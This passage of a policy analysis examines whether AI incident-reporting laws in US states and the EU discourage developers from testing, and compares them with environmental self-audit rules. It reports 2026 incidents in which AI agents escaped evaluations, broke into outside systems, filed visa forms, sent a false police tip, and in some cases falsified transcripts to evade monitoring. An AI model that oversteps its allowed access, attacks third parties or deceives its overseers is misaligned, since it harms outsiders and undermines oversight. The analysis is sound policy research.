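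This falls short of constructive knowledge, because the reporting deadlines depend on what the developer has actually learned. They stop a company from holding suspicious logs without acting on them, but they have no such effect on a company that keeps no logs.

Reports from the public and from employees can make ignorance less useful to a company. All three states must set up a way for the public to report incidents, and California and Illinois protect employees who disclose serious dangers or violations of the law. If a company skips a test it had promised to run, its employees have no result to disclose, but they can reveal that the test was skipped.

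Once a developer has reported an incident, its duty to report nearly ends. The initial report needs little more than a date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies. If the developer later learns more, it "may" file an amended report. A company can therefore investigate the causes thoroughly without adding to what it must disclose, an advantage that drafters might overlook. However, the state may never learn the causes. New York's office has the power to consider requiring more information after an incident, which would help the state but give developers a reason to investigate less.

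### The European Union requires the test itself

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's term for frontier models, to evaluate those models using state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A provider that skips the evaluation breaks the law even if the model isn't dangerous, so it can't lawfully avoid a bad result in the simplest way, by not testing.

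The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million, far more than any single fine under the state laws.

A company could still run a weak test. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act, addresses this by expecting evaluation results for a "fully elicited" model, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. Experts still disagree about how much elicitation is enough, so a regulator and a developer could argue at length over whether a test met that standard. Under SB 53, the regulator would first have to show that the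 developer had promised to test thoroughly.

Article 55 also requires providers to "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay". A provider that doesn't monitor for incidents, or that monitors carefully but keeps no records, therefore breaches this duty even if it has nothing to report. The state laws require a developer to describe how it identifies incidents, but let it choose the method.

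| Duty | Trigger | Does the law require testing or monitoring? | Does looking less mean having less to report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| States: publish a safety framework | Being a large frontier developer | No, only a description of it | No, but promising little allows the developer to test little |
| States: publish test summaries | Releasing a new or substantially modified model | Only what the framework promises | Yes, although outsiders can see some of the gaps |
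| States: summarize internal-use risk | Having carried out an assessment | Only what the framework promises | Yes |
| California: report critical incidents | Discovering one | Only what the framework promises | Yes, unless someone else notices |
| New York and Illinois: report critical incidents | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief (in New York, also determining that one happened) | Only what the framework promises | Yes, but the developer can't ignore facts it already has |
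| EU: evaluate the model | Providing a model with systemic risk | Yes, including adversarial testing | A missing test is a violation, but a weak one may escape notice |
| EU: report serious incidents | A serious incident | Yes, the provider must track and document incidents | Sometimes, but failing to track them is a violation |

### Triggers that depend on the developer's judgment

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same words, and three of the definition's four categories require harm. One applies when someone is hurt or killed because a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were altered, stolen or accessed without authorization. Another applies when a loss of control injures or kills someone. The third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property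 damage, from a single incident.

The remaining category does not require that anyone be harmed. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behavior and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk."

Anyone can observe a death, although it may take an investigation to connect it with an AI model. Deciding whether an event demonstrates increased catastrophic risk requires judgment, and the developer is the first to judge. If it has tested its model thoroughly, it may know that the model that behaved deceptively is also unusually good at hacking, and conclude that it must report the deception. A developer that has done little testing can honestly say it doesn't know whether the risk has increased. Arnold and Llerena object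 to such a condition because officials need incident reports before they can learn whether a risk has grown.

The exclusion for tests is better designed. If a developer tests whether its model will deceive it and finds that it does, the result isn't a reportable incident. The result may still belong in a transparency report, but the 15-day or 72-hour deadline doesn't apply. If staff notice the same behavior while monitoring ordinary use, the deadline may apply. The rule therefore protects deliberate testing for deception but makes everyday monitoring relatively more burdensome.

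The Institute for Law & AI wants California to base reporting on events instead, such as a model circumventing its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, whether or not anyone is harmed. Developers would have less room to justify not reporting. But even an objective event can be visible only to the developer, so clearer triggers reduce under-reporting but don't by themselves make a company search for problems. If every escape from a test environment were reportable, a company with excellent monitoring would file more reports than a careless one and might appear less safe.

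### The Hugging Face breach under state law

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how much these definitions leave out. It caused no physical injury and only limited financial harm, so the three categories that require harm don't apply. Arnold and Llerena find that each part of the deception category is open to dispute.

The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its evaluation with stolen answers. That may count as deception, or the agents may simply have used every available means to finish the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The Institute for Law & AI has since written that some of them falsified their transcripts, which makes deception easier to establish.

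The exclusion for tests probably doesn't help OpenAI, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking in a closed environment and nobody had planned for an attack on a real company.

The hardest part is deciding whether there was a catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider the breach far from an event that might kill dozens of people or cause a billion dollars in damage. However, the statutes list autonomous cyberattacks and evading a developer's control among the kinds of conduct that could lead to catastrophe, and the agents did both. But the definition also requires a link to harm on a huge scale, and a single intrusion with modest losses doesn't clearly show one.

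California also requires reports only about frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Public information doesn't establish whether the unreleased model chiefly responsible for the breach passed that threshold. The law might still cover the incident because of the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol.

On balance, OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it owed California no report, and the state appears to see a gap in the law. Executive Order N-9-26 directs California's Government Operations Agency to recommend changes, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers events like this one, but only new legislation can make those changes. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* still listed among California's remaining tasks making sure that the government receives sufficient information about serious incidents. SB 53's own yearly review, which starts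 in January 2027, covers the definitions of frontier models and their developers but not the definition of an incident.

### The same breach under EU law

OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, though it's unclear whether the company was required to.

The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, which must include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of certain fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law & AI thinks only harm to property could plausibly fit, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. (California counts intangible property, but the damage has to exceed $1 billion.)

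The European Commission has tried to fill the gap. Its guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice contains a similar rule. The Institute argues that this includes attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, since the guidelines mention "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of a secure environment. That reading seems sensible, because a regulator would want a report about a model that attacks strangers. However, neither document binds the courts, which could still apply the Act's narrower definition.

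The Act also may not cover unreleased models, because it generally applies to models that a provider has placed on the EU market. OpenAI said it did not intend to release the internal model that drove most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale on July 9, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. The Institute considers Sol the more natural basis for a duty to report. Both the Act and the Code cover incidents to which a model contributed indirectly, and a useful report about Sol would have to describe the internal model too. Some legal writers argue that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, although enforcement has to wait until launch.

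An incident involving only internal models would be harder to fit within the Act. If the Act doesn't cover such models, a developer can examine them without having to report what it finds. Reporting duties then wouldn't discourage it from looking for danger, but the regulator would remain uninformed. The developer might also have no duty to evaluate these models, in which case the public would depend entirely on the developer having its own reasons to do so.

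The uncertainty may already affect what companies report. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about the incident. That was under-reporting if Article 55 covered the incident and lawful if it didn't, but in either case it isn't evidence that OpenAI avoided looking for danger.

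### Whether punishing false statements rewards vagueness

All three states prohibit a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks.

Critics objected to this kind of liability because precise claims are easier to prove false than vague ones. They raised the objection during the debate over SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and again about SB 53. A later experiment might contradict a developer's claim that its model can't help a novice make a pathogen, but it would be hard to disprove a claim that the developer takes biological risks seriously. Knowledge can also increase the risk of liability. A company with one worrying test result has to consider it whenever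 it describes the model as safe, while a company that never ran the test can truthfully say that it knows of no problem.

The statutes partly address this problem. They excuse a mistaken claim if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances." A careful developer that tests its model and reports what it found should therefore be safe even if it turns out to be wrong. A developer that says its model is safe without having checked has less protection, because although it may believe the claim, it would have to persuade a court that the belief was reasonable. Read this way, the exception comes close to a constructive knowledge standard and gives developers a reason to test before they make reassuring statements.

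A large developer also can't be entirely vague, because it must summarize its assessments and their results when it releases a model. A summary that left out the one alarming result could be misleading even if every sentence in it were true.

These replies work best against confident claims. They do little about a developer that promises few tests, runs them, and accurately says that it has not examined the other risks. The state laws allow it to say nothing more about those risks. A prohibition on false statements can't make the developer investigate them, though it can make it more careful about what it claims to know.

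## What AI developers have looked for and reported so far

The reporting laws allow developers to look less hard for danger, but that doesn't show that any developer has done so. Three measures would suggest that the laws had this effect, though each can mislead: developers running fewer or weaker tests on each model, developers taking longer to discover incidents, and outsiders finding a larger share of incidents.

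The number of tests a developer runs can fall for good reasons, such as dropping a test that every new model passes, and can rise even if a law discourages some tests. Anthropic began testing its models for hacking ability in February 2025 with a set of 40 challenges and has added more sets as its models improved, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026). Its number of tests would probably have grown with or without a reporting law.

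A developer's average delay in discovering incidents can grow because it searches harder, while a developer that never searched would have no delays to measure. In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 old test runs and found break-ins going back to April. In August, it found another from January in transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) that the first search had missed, according to its later assessment. That incident was about seven months old when Anthropic found it, which made the company's average delay look worse.

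The share of incidents that outsiders find depends on how hard they look and which incidents are counted. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Outsiders would seem far less important if all of those incidents were counted as OpenAI's own discoveries than if only the incidents that made headlines were counted.

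### Five incidents from 2026

In each case below, a model that its developer was training or testing acted on real computer systems outside the company.

| Incident | When it happened | Who discovered it | When the developer knew | Whom the developer told | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face noticed the break-in, and OpenAI later identified its own agents | July 20, a day after it noticed suspicious activity on its own systems | Hugging Face on July 20, the public on July 21, and EU authorities | No, according to California officials; unclear in the EU |
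| OpenAI agents flood RubyGems | May, mostly May 11–12 | RubyGems noticed the attack, and outside researchers traced it to OpenAI | Unknown, but it confirmed its role in September | Apparently not RubyGems, before the researchers published | Unclear |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | OpenAI, while reviewing old records | By August 12 | The agency that runs the portal, on September 10 | Australia had no mandatory reporting of AI incidents; unclear elsewhere |
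| Anthropic models break into three organizations | From April | Anthropic, while reviewing old records | July 24 | Its testing partner and the victims from July 27, the public on July 30 | Probably not in California; unclear in the EU |
| Anthropic model submits 20 US visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Anthropic, while reviewing old records | Late September | The State Department on October 8, the White House and the public on October 9 | No clear duty |

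Some published dates conflict. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) puts the Medicare incident in July, but according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, documents the government gave parliament put it in the early hours of June 19, Australian time. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of the visa forms to August 2025, but MeriTalk, citing the *New York Times*, puts all 20 between May and August 2026.

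The answers in the last column are mostly "no" or "unclear", so these cases are weak evidence of how developers behave when they clearly must report. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research institute GovAI, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements. GovAI takes this as a sign of gaps in the reporting laws.

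The table also separates two delays that news coverage often combines. The time from incident to discovery depends partly on how hard the developer looks, while the time from discovery to notification depends on its willingness to report. Anthropic took about three months to discover the first of its three break-ins, then three days to start telling the victims. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to discover the Medicare incident, then at least four more to tell the agency. A deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened only the second delay.

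### How closely the companies were watching

OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and advised that it didn't need to stop. On July 5, they found that agents had taken control of an internal software service, shut it down, and told its maker about the flaw. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and the next day agents found another way out.

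OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of these signals could have led it to act earlier. The company was looking, but the people who saw the signals didn't understand their importance or didn't pass them on. The discovery disincentive doesn't explain this very well, since a company trying to avoid learning of problems would have little reason to investigate alerts and report a flaw to a supplier.

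OpenAI's conduct after the breach also looks more like confusion than concealment. When Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, OpenAI asked the company whether it had been affected, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them, and realized that its own agents were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had reported the unknown attacker to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

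Anthropic monitored its evaluations less closely. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but usually had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew that a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet.

Anthropic's first search found six runs in which a model broke into a real system, or about one in every 23,500. A small sample would usually miss incidents this rare. Anthropic hasn't published what share of the runs it had read, but if it had read a random 1%, for example, it would have had only about a 6% chance of reading any of the six.

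Greg Casar, a member of Congress, made a similar criticism in a letter to Anthropic, writing that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents (Casar, 2026). California's reporting law had been in force since January, so the monitoring may have been thin because the law discouraged looking. Other possible explanations are that monitoring was expensive, or that nobody imagined a supposedly sealed test was open to the internet. Anthropic's account supports the last explanation, but the company has an interest in people believing it.

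### The searches that followed

What OpenAI and Anthropic did after July is hard to reconcile with the idea that reporting duties make developers stop looking.

On July 21, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic started its own review two days later and said the announcement had prompted it. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software checked them for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million to Claude, which examined them more closely and found no other incidents as serious as the first four. Anthropic then looked for milder incidents and found the visa applications and a false tip that a model had sent to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder.

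OpenAI's search was larger. It found the Medicare incident in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. By October the company was searching about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 specialized chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Two days of searching cost more than the maximum fine for one violation of California's law, so fear of such a fine is unlikely to be the main reason for the search.

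Some of these incidents might otherwise have stayed hidden. Anthropic's first announcement covered three organizations. It had reached two of them by then, and neither had noticed the break-in. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the Australian inquiry that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't emailed the agency.

Anthropic's review also shows that one company's disclosure led a competitor to search its own records and find something, an effect the worked example left out. A reporting duty could therefore lead to more searching across the industry, even if it discourages the company that has to report first. But this happened once, after an unusually dramatic incident, and a routine report that stays in a regulator's files wouldn't have the same effect.

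Developers have reported worrying test results as well as incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced that models reached danger thresholds in the companies' own safety policies. Anthropic has also reported failures of its safeguards, including one covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It said it did so partly to prompt other developers to check for similar problems.

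But a company can change the thresholds it announces. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, The Next Web reports, and now covers only AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The public still learned about this ability, which might have crossed the old threshold. A developer that can change its thresholds has less to lose from a thorough test, so it may be more willing to test, but the results may also have less effect on what it does.

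### Why the companies may have gone public

Publicity is one possible motive, because announcing that a model has escaped from a secure test also advertises how capable it is. Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* notes that people began debating OpenAI's motives soon after its announcement. This explanation fits the Hugging Face breach best, because the agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw. It fits the visa applications badly, because customers aren't impressed by a model that fills in the wrong form and leaves it incomplete.

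A company can also gain a reputation for honesty. In its July announcement, Anthropic compared itself with OpenAI, noting that it had found its incidents through its own review and that its models had used an open internet connection rather than breaking out. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' behavior. In a later assessment, it withdrew this more flattering description because it had concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real.

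The companies may also have expected someone else to expose them. This explains OpenAI's prompt announcement about Hugging Face well, since the victim had already gone public and called in the police. It also partly explains Anthropic's announcement, because one of its models had put a malicious software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems installed it, and outsiders might have traced the package after OpenAI's admission. Outsiders were able to find incidents themselves. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported one from its own tests of an Anthropic model, and in September researchers at the nonprofit Nightingale Collective traced two sets of attacks to OpenAI. Fear of exposure explains the disclosure of the false police tip less well, because the police website's spam filter had caught the tip before any investigator saw it.

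Pending regulation gave both companies another reason to appear cooperative. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). In the US, President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to coordinate AI policy, and Anthropic told the force about the visa applications five days later. The force may have affected when Anthropic disclosed them, but it can't have prompted the search, which began in July.

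Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position may want to disclose bad news before investors discover it. It may also have been sincerely concerned about safety, and it probably acted from several motives at once. But lawmakers shouldn't assume the same openness will continue once the publicity fades and the rules are settled.

### Late reports and missing ones

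The RubyGems attack is the clearest case of an AI developer not reporting an incident. OpenAI's agents uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages over two days in May, and RubyGems had to close new registrations for four days, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or listed "oai" as their author. Nightingale Collective published its findings in September and said it understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own.

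Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sees two possibilities. OpenAI may still have been unable to find the attack in its records after the Hugging Face breach, which would be a failure of search, or it may have known and chosen not to tell RubyGems, which would be under-reporting. Both are plausible. OpenAI's review had found the Medicare incident by August 12, so it could find some old incidents. But the company then kept the Medicare incident to itself for four weeks, and it might have been doing the same with the RubyGems attack.

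OpenAI sent the Medicare report late, to an address where the public can report security flaws, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office didn't hear about it for another week. Kwon said that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, and that it had since learned to notify people even with partial information. Wanting more facts is a believable reason for some delay, and a deadline that allowed later updates to the report would address it.

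AI companies have often disclosed incidents like these weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to a Reuters story that CNA carried on November 12. This is good evidence that companies report slowly, but weaker evidence that they are reluctant to look for danger.

### What happened to the companies that disclosed

Disclosing incidents brought OpenAI and Anthropic criticism from officials. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and that an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges. The inquiry was also to examine why Australia's security agencies hadn't noticed the breach. Philadelphia police criticized Anthropic over the false tip, which a model had sent on July 18. Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told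 the police on October 7.

The White House responded to Anthropic's October disclosure by saying that notification and repair were "not optional" for any AI company. It also said it would not tolerate late reports, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, but the statement named no penalties. Jay Clayton, head of the Super Intelligence Force, later said of companies whose AI products hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

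Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic on August 10 and again on September 2, complaining that the company had withheld its logs and had not fully answered most of his questions. Because OpenAI had admitted that one of its teams noticed warning signs in May, he also asked whether anyone at Anthropic had noticed something similar, and whether Anthropic would publish a report as detailed as OpenAI's.

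Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that, as long as reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that a candid report could be just as useful to a prosecutor or a plaintiff as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. All of this raises the cost of disclosing a danger (D in the worked example).

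Most of the anger, however, was about delay, and a company could avoid much of it by reporting sooner, without searching any less. Officials also criticized developers for failing to notice incidents, as Casar did with Anthropic, which makes ignorance riskier. Both companies kept searching after the first rebukes, but stopping then would have drawn attention, so their persistence doesn't show what a developer would do if nobody was watching.

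Other developers may have noticed that a company would have avoided most of this trouble if it had found nothing, at least until someone else discovered its incidents.

### Why Anthropic stopped its hacking tests

Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day its review first found signs that Claude had reached the internet. It soon restarted the internal ones. External evaluations of unreleased models remained suspended for "several weeks", according to Reuters, and had resumed by August 31. Anthropic was therefore doing less testing for part of the summer while a reporting law was in force, and someone counting tests might take this as evidence that the law discouraged the company from looking for danger.

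Safety explains the halt better, because the tests themselves had caused the harm and running them again before fixing the problem could have harmed someone else. OpenAI resumed its evaluations too soon, and its agents escaped again a day later. During the halt, Anthropic built software that blocks escape attempts and alerts staff. It also asked outside testers to cut off internet access by default and check that their tests were properly sealed.

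Two other facts support this reading. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training. This slows product development, so it is an expensive way to avoid a few reports. Anthropic was also searching its old records during the halt, which a company worried mainly about having to report would not have done.

Reporting risk may still have played some part in the decision to suspend the tests. A suspended test can't produce a new incident, and Anthropic was about to face questions about the old ones. The external evaluations also stayed suspended for longer, and outside testers are the most likely to publish something Anthropic would rather keep quiet. But all the break-ins had happened in tests that an outside company built, so a concern for safety would have led to the same choice.

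A later restriction may have a more lasting effect on testing. In October, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behavior, according to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic, because Anthropic can't observe whether a model would misuse a real website. If the restriction became permanent, Anthropic would have fewer incidents to report and would know less about its models, even if its only motive was safety.

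### What a proper comparison would need

These cases provide much better evidence of how developers report danger than of how they search for it. Emails and announcements have dates, so outsiders can work out how long a company kept quiet. But outsiders can't see how many tests the company considered and rejected, how hard it tried to bring out a model's abilities, or what share of the transcripts anyone read. The sample also includes only incidents that someone found, so a developer that never looked for danger would be missing from it.

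There is also no comparison group, because all five incidents happened after the EU and California duties took effect, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both subject to them. Even with records from earlier years, a simple before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret, because AI agents became much more capable over the same period and their developers had more to look for.

A better study would compare, within the same company, tests whose results must go to a regulator with tests whose results need not. If a reporting duty discourages looking for danger, effort on the reportable tests should fall relative to the others once the duty begins. Researchers would need to know how many times each test was run, how much computing power it used and what share of its transcripts was reviewed, with records starting before the law took effect.

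Developers have published only partial information about their testing. Anthropic's figure of 141,006 runs is unusually specific, but Casar complained that the company hadn't fully explained which models, types of test and period it covered. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was testing more or less than the year before.

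## What happened when environmental law rewarded self-audits

US environmental law provides comparison groups, which the AI cases lack. In the 1990s, some states began protecting companies that searched their own factories for violations, while others did not. The federal government introduced a separate reward.

The companies in these studies could usually choose whether to report what they found. They still had a reason not to look, because an audit leaves evidence that a regulator might obtain. The studies are therefore about how companies respond to that risk. An AI developer under a disclosure mandate faces the same risk, along with the consequences of having to report what it finds.

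### Coors and the call for protection

In an environmental self-audit, a company checks whether it is obeying environmental law. The audit can be as simple as a manager looking over the site and its permits, or it can involve consultants analyzing soil and water (Friesen 2000, *Creating Incentives for Industry Self-Policing*). Some plants need far more checking than a regulator could do. Occidental Petroleum, for example, had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at its Texas facilities and then interpret at least 4 million measurements (Pfaff and Sanchirico 2004, *Big Field, Small Potatoes*).

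Pfaff and Sanchirico describe several companies whose audits revealed that practices they had thought harmless were releasing illegal amounts of pollution. The companies reported this to regulators, who might never have detected it, and received significant fines instead of credit for fixing the problems. The most famous case is the brewing company Coors's dispute with Colorado.

Industry cited such cases because a company that had never measured its emissions would probably have paid nothing. Its factory would also have kept polluting. The Coors case shows that reporting its own emissions could cost a company money, but not how many other companies stopped checking theirs as a result.

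### What the states offered

Oregon passed the first audit privilege law in 1993. An audit privilege keeps a company's internal audit documents out of court or away from regulators. Many states also adopted immunity laws, which cancel the penalty for a violation that a company finds, reports and corrects.

Guerrero and Innes (2008) note in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* that the privilege didn't cover information that a company was legally required to report, and that a company typically lost the privilege if it didn't diligently correct the violation. Most states applied their protections only to administrative and civil cases, so prosecutors could still use an audit report in a criminal trial.

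Guerrero and Innes, whose count covers the years to 2003, found 20 states with both privilege and immunity, four with only privilege, and two with only immunity. Another 17 states offered neither but had passed milder "self-policing" laws, which reduced penalties on roughly the federal government's terms.

### The federal Audit Policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed both privilege and immunity. In December 1995 it offered reduced penalties instead, under a policy usually called the Audit Policy, and it revised the terms in 2000.

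An EPA fine has two parts. The "gravity" part punishes the violation according to its seriousness, and the "economic benefit" part takes back whatever the company saved by breaking the law. A company that meets all the policy's conditions pays none of the gravity part, but it may still have to pay the economic benefit part. Otherwise, it would have an advantage over competitors that spent the money to comply.

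EPA lists nine conditions:

1. The company found the violation through an audit or a compliance management system.
2. The law did not already require the monitoring, sampling or audit that revealed it.
3. The company told EPA in writing within 21 days of discovering it.
4. It did so before a regulator would probably have found the violation, either alone or with a third party's help.
5. It corrected the violation and repaired the damage, in most cases within 60 days of discovery.
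6. It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. The same or a closely related violation had not occurred at that facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's facilities in the past five.
8. The violation caused no serious harm, created no imminent and substantial danger, and broke no existing order or consent agreement.
9. The company cooperated with EPA.

A company that meets every condition except the first gets a 75% reduction in the gravity part. EPA also generally won't recommend criminal prosecution of a company that qualifies, and it promises not to routinely request audit reports.

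GTE, a telephone company, received one of the largest reductions. It had committed 600 violations at 314 facilities by failing to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid and failing to write spill plans for its diesel fuel. EPA waived a gravity penalty of $2.38 million, and GTE paid only the $52,264 it had saved by not complying. If GTE had discovered the violations by chance and met all the other conditions, it would also have owed a quarter of the gravity penalty, or about $647,000 in total.

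The original policy allowed only 10 days for disclosure, a problem that EPA staff describe in *EPA's Audit Policy Spells Success for Corporate Users, EPA, the Public* (Stoner and Gibson, 1999). Users asked for a longer deadline more often than for any other change, and a large share of the companies that missed the 10-day deadline reported between day 11 and day 21. The longer period that replaced it starts when any employee has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred, so a company can't extend it by keeping the news from its managers. A reasonable belief also starts the reporting period under New York's AI law.

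The eighth condition leaves companies with a reason not to look for their most serious violations. A company that suspects it has poisoned a water supply can't count on the discount it could expect for a missing form. EPA excludes serious harm because forgiving it would weaken the incentive to prevent it.

Under the second condition, EPA rewards only searches that go beyond what the law requires. Anyone combining a similar discount with minimum testing requirements for AI would have to decide whether the required tests could qualify for it.

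### The argument over privilege

EPA argued that companies didn't need a privilege because auditing had expanded rapidly without one. Companies worried that their audit reports would be used as evidence, but EPA said it rarely did this. It also argued that a privilege would keep environmental information from the public and make it harder for states to enforce the law.

EPA backed this position by threatening to take regulatory authority away from states whose laws went too far. Texas and Michigan amended their laws in 1997 to meet federal requirements on enforcement and public access to information.

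Companies replied that an audit report could guide prosecutors to violations, and that EPA could still ask for one despite promising not to do so routinely. The Audit Policy was also only guidance for EPA staff, so a company that disclosed a violation had no enforceable right to the discount. EPA also didn't control everyone who might use the information. Private citizens can sue polluters under several environmental laws, and Pfaff and Sanchirico think a company that admits to illegal emissions is more exposed to such suits than one that admits to missing paperwork.

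EPA's claim that auditing was growing is weak evidence against a privilege, because auditing might have grown faster with one. Its claim that it rarely used audit reports weakens its case, because losing access to reports it seldom needed would do little to hinder enforcement. The objection about public access is stronger, since neighbors and private plaintiffs would lose evidence they had no other way to get.

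### Whether companies audited more

The most direct evidence comes from a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures. Two EPA lawyers describe it in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws* (Stoner and Miller, 1999). The EPA paid for the survey but did not write the questions or conduct the interviews. Interviewers spoke to environmental managers at 988 manufacturing facilities with major pollution permits in more than 30 states.

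| Answer | States with privilege and immunity laws | States with milder audit policies | States with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility carries out audits | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Facility carried out audits four years earlier | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Auditing facility has disclosed a violation it found | 28% | 29% | 29% |
| Non-auditing facility says fear of how others would use the report was a very important reason | 47% | 36% | 57% |

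Over four years, auditing increased least in the states with privilege and immunity laws, though none of the differences between the groups of states was statistically significant. In the states with these laws, 62% of the managers who knew about the law said it had made no difference to their audit program, and another 27% said it had made only a minor one.

Stoner and Miller overstate their findings when they conclude that the promised benefits of these laws "simply do not exist." If the 988 facilities were divided evenly among the three groups, a true increase in auditing of about four percentage points would still fit the results. The survey makes a large increase unlikely, and a very large one was impossible because about 80% of facilities audited anyway.

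The survey also had a response rate of 41%, and managers whose factories never audit may have been less willing to respond. It covered only manufacturers with major permits, so smaller businesses may have reacted differently. The percentages count facilities that audit, however thoroughly, so a factory that switched from testing its wastewater to checking its paperwork would give the same answer as before.

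The last row of the table lends some support to industry's argument. Only about 200 of the facilities did not audit, but around half of those said fear of an enforcement action or lawsuit was a very important reason. Stoner and Miller rank this reason second, behind having few compliance problems, but their figures show that managers in two of the three groups of states cited the fear more often. The reasons people give an interviewer may not be their real ones, but the discovery disincentive does seem to have affected some factories.

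Most other facilities had a stronger reason to audit. About 90% of facilities said it was very important to measure their compliance and to find and correct violations before an inspector did. This reason may not apply to AI developers, because a dangerous model, unlike illegal pollution, may not violate any law.

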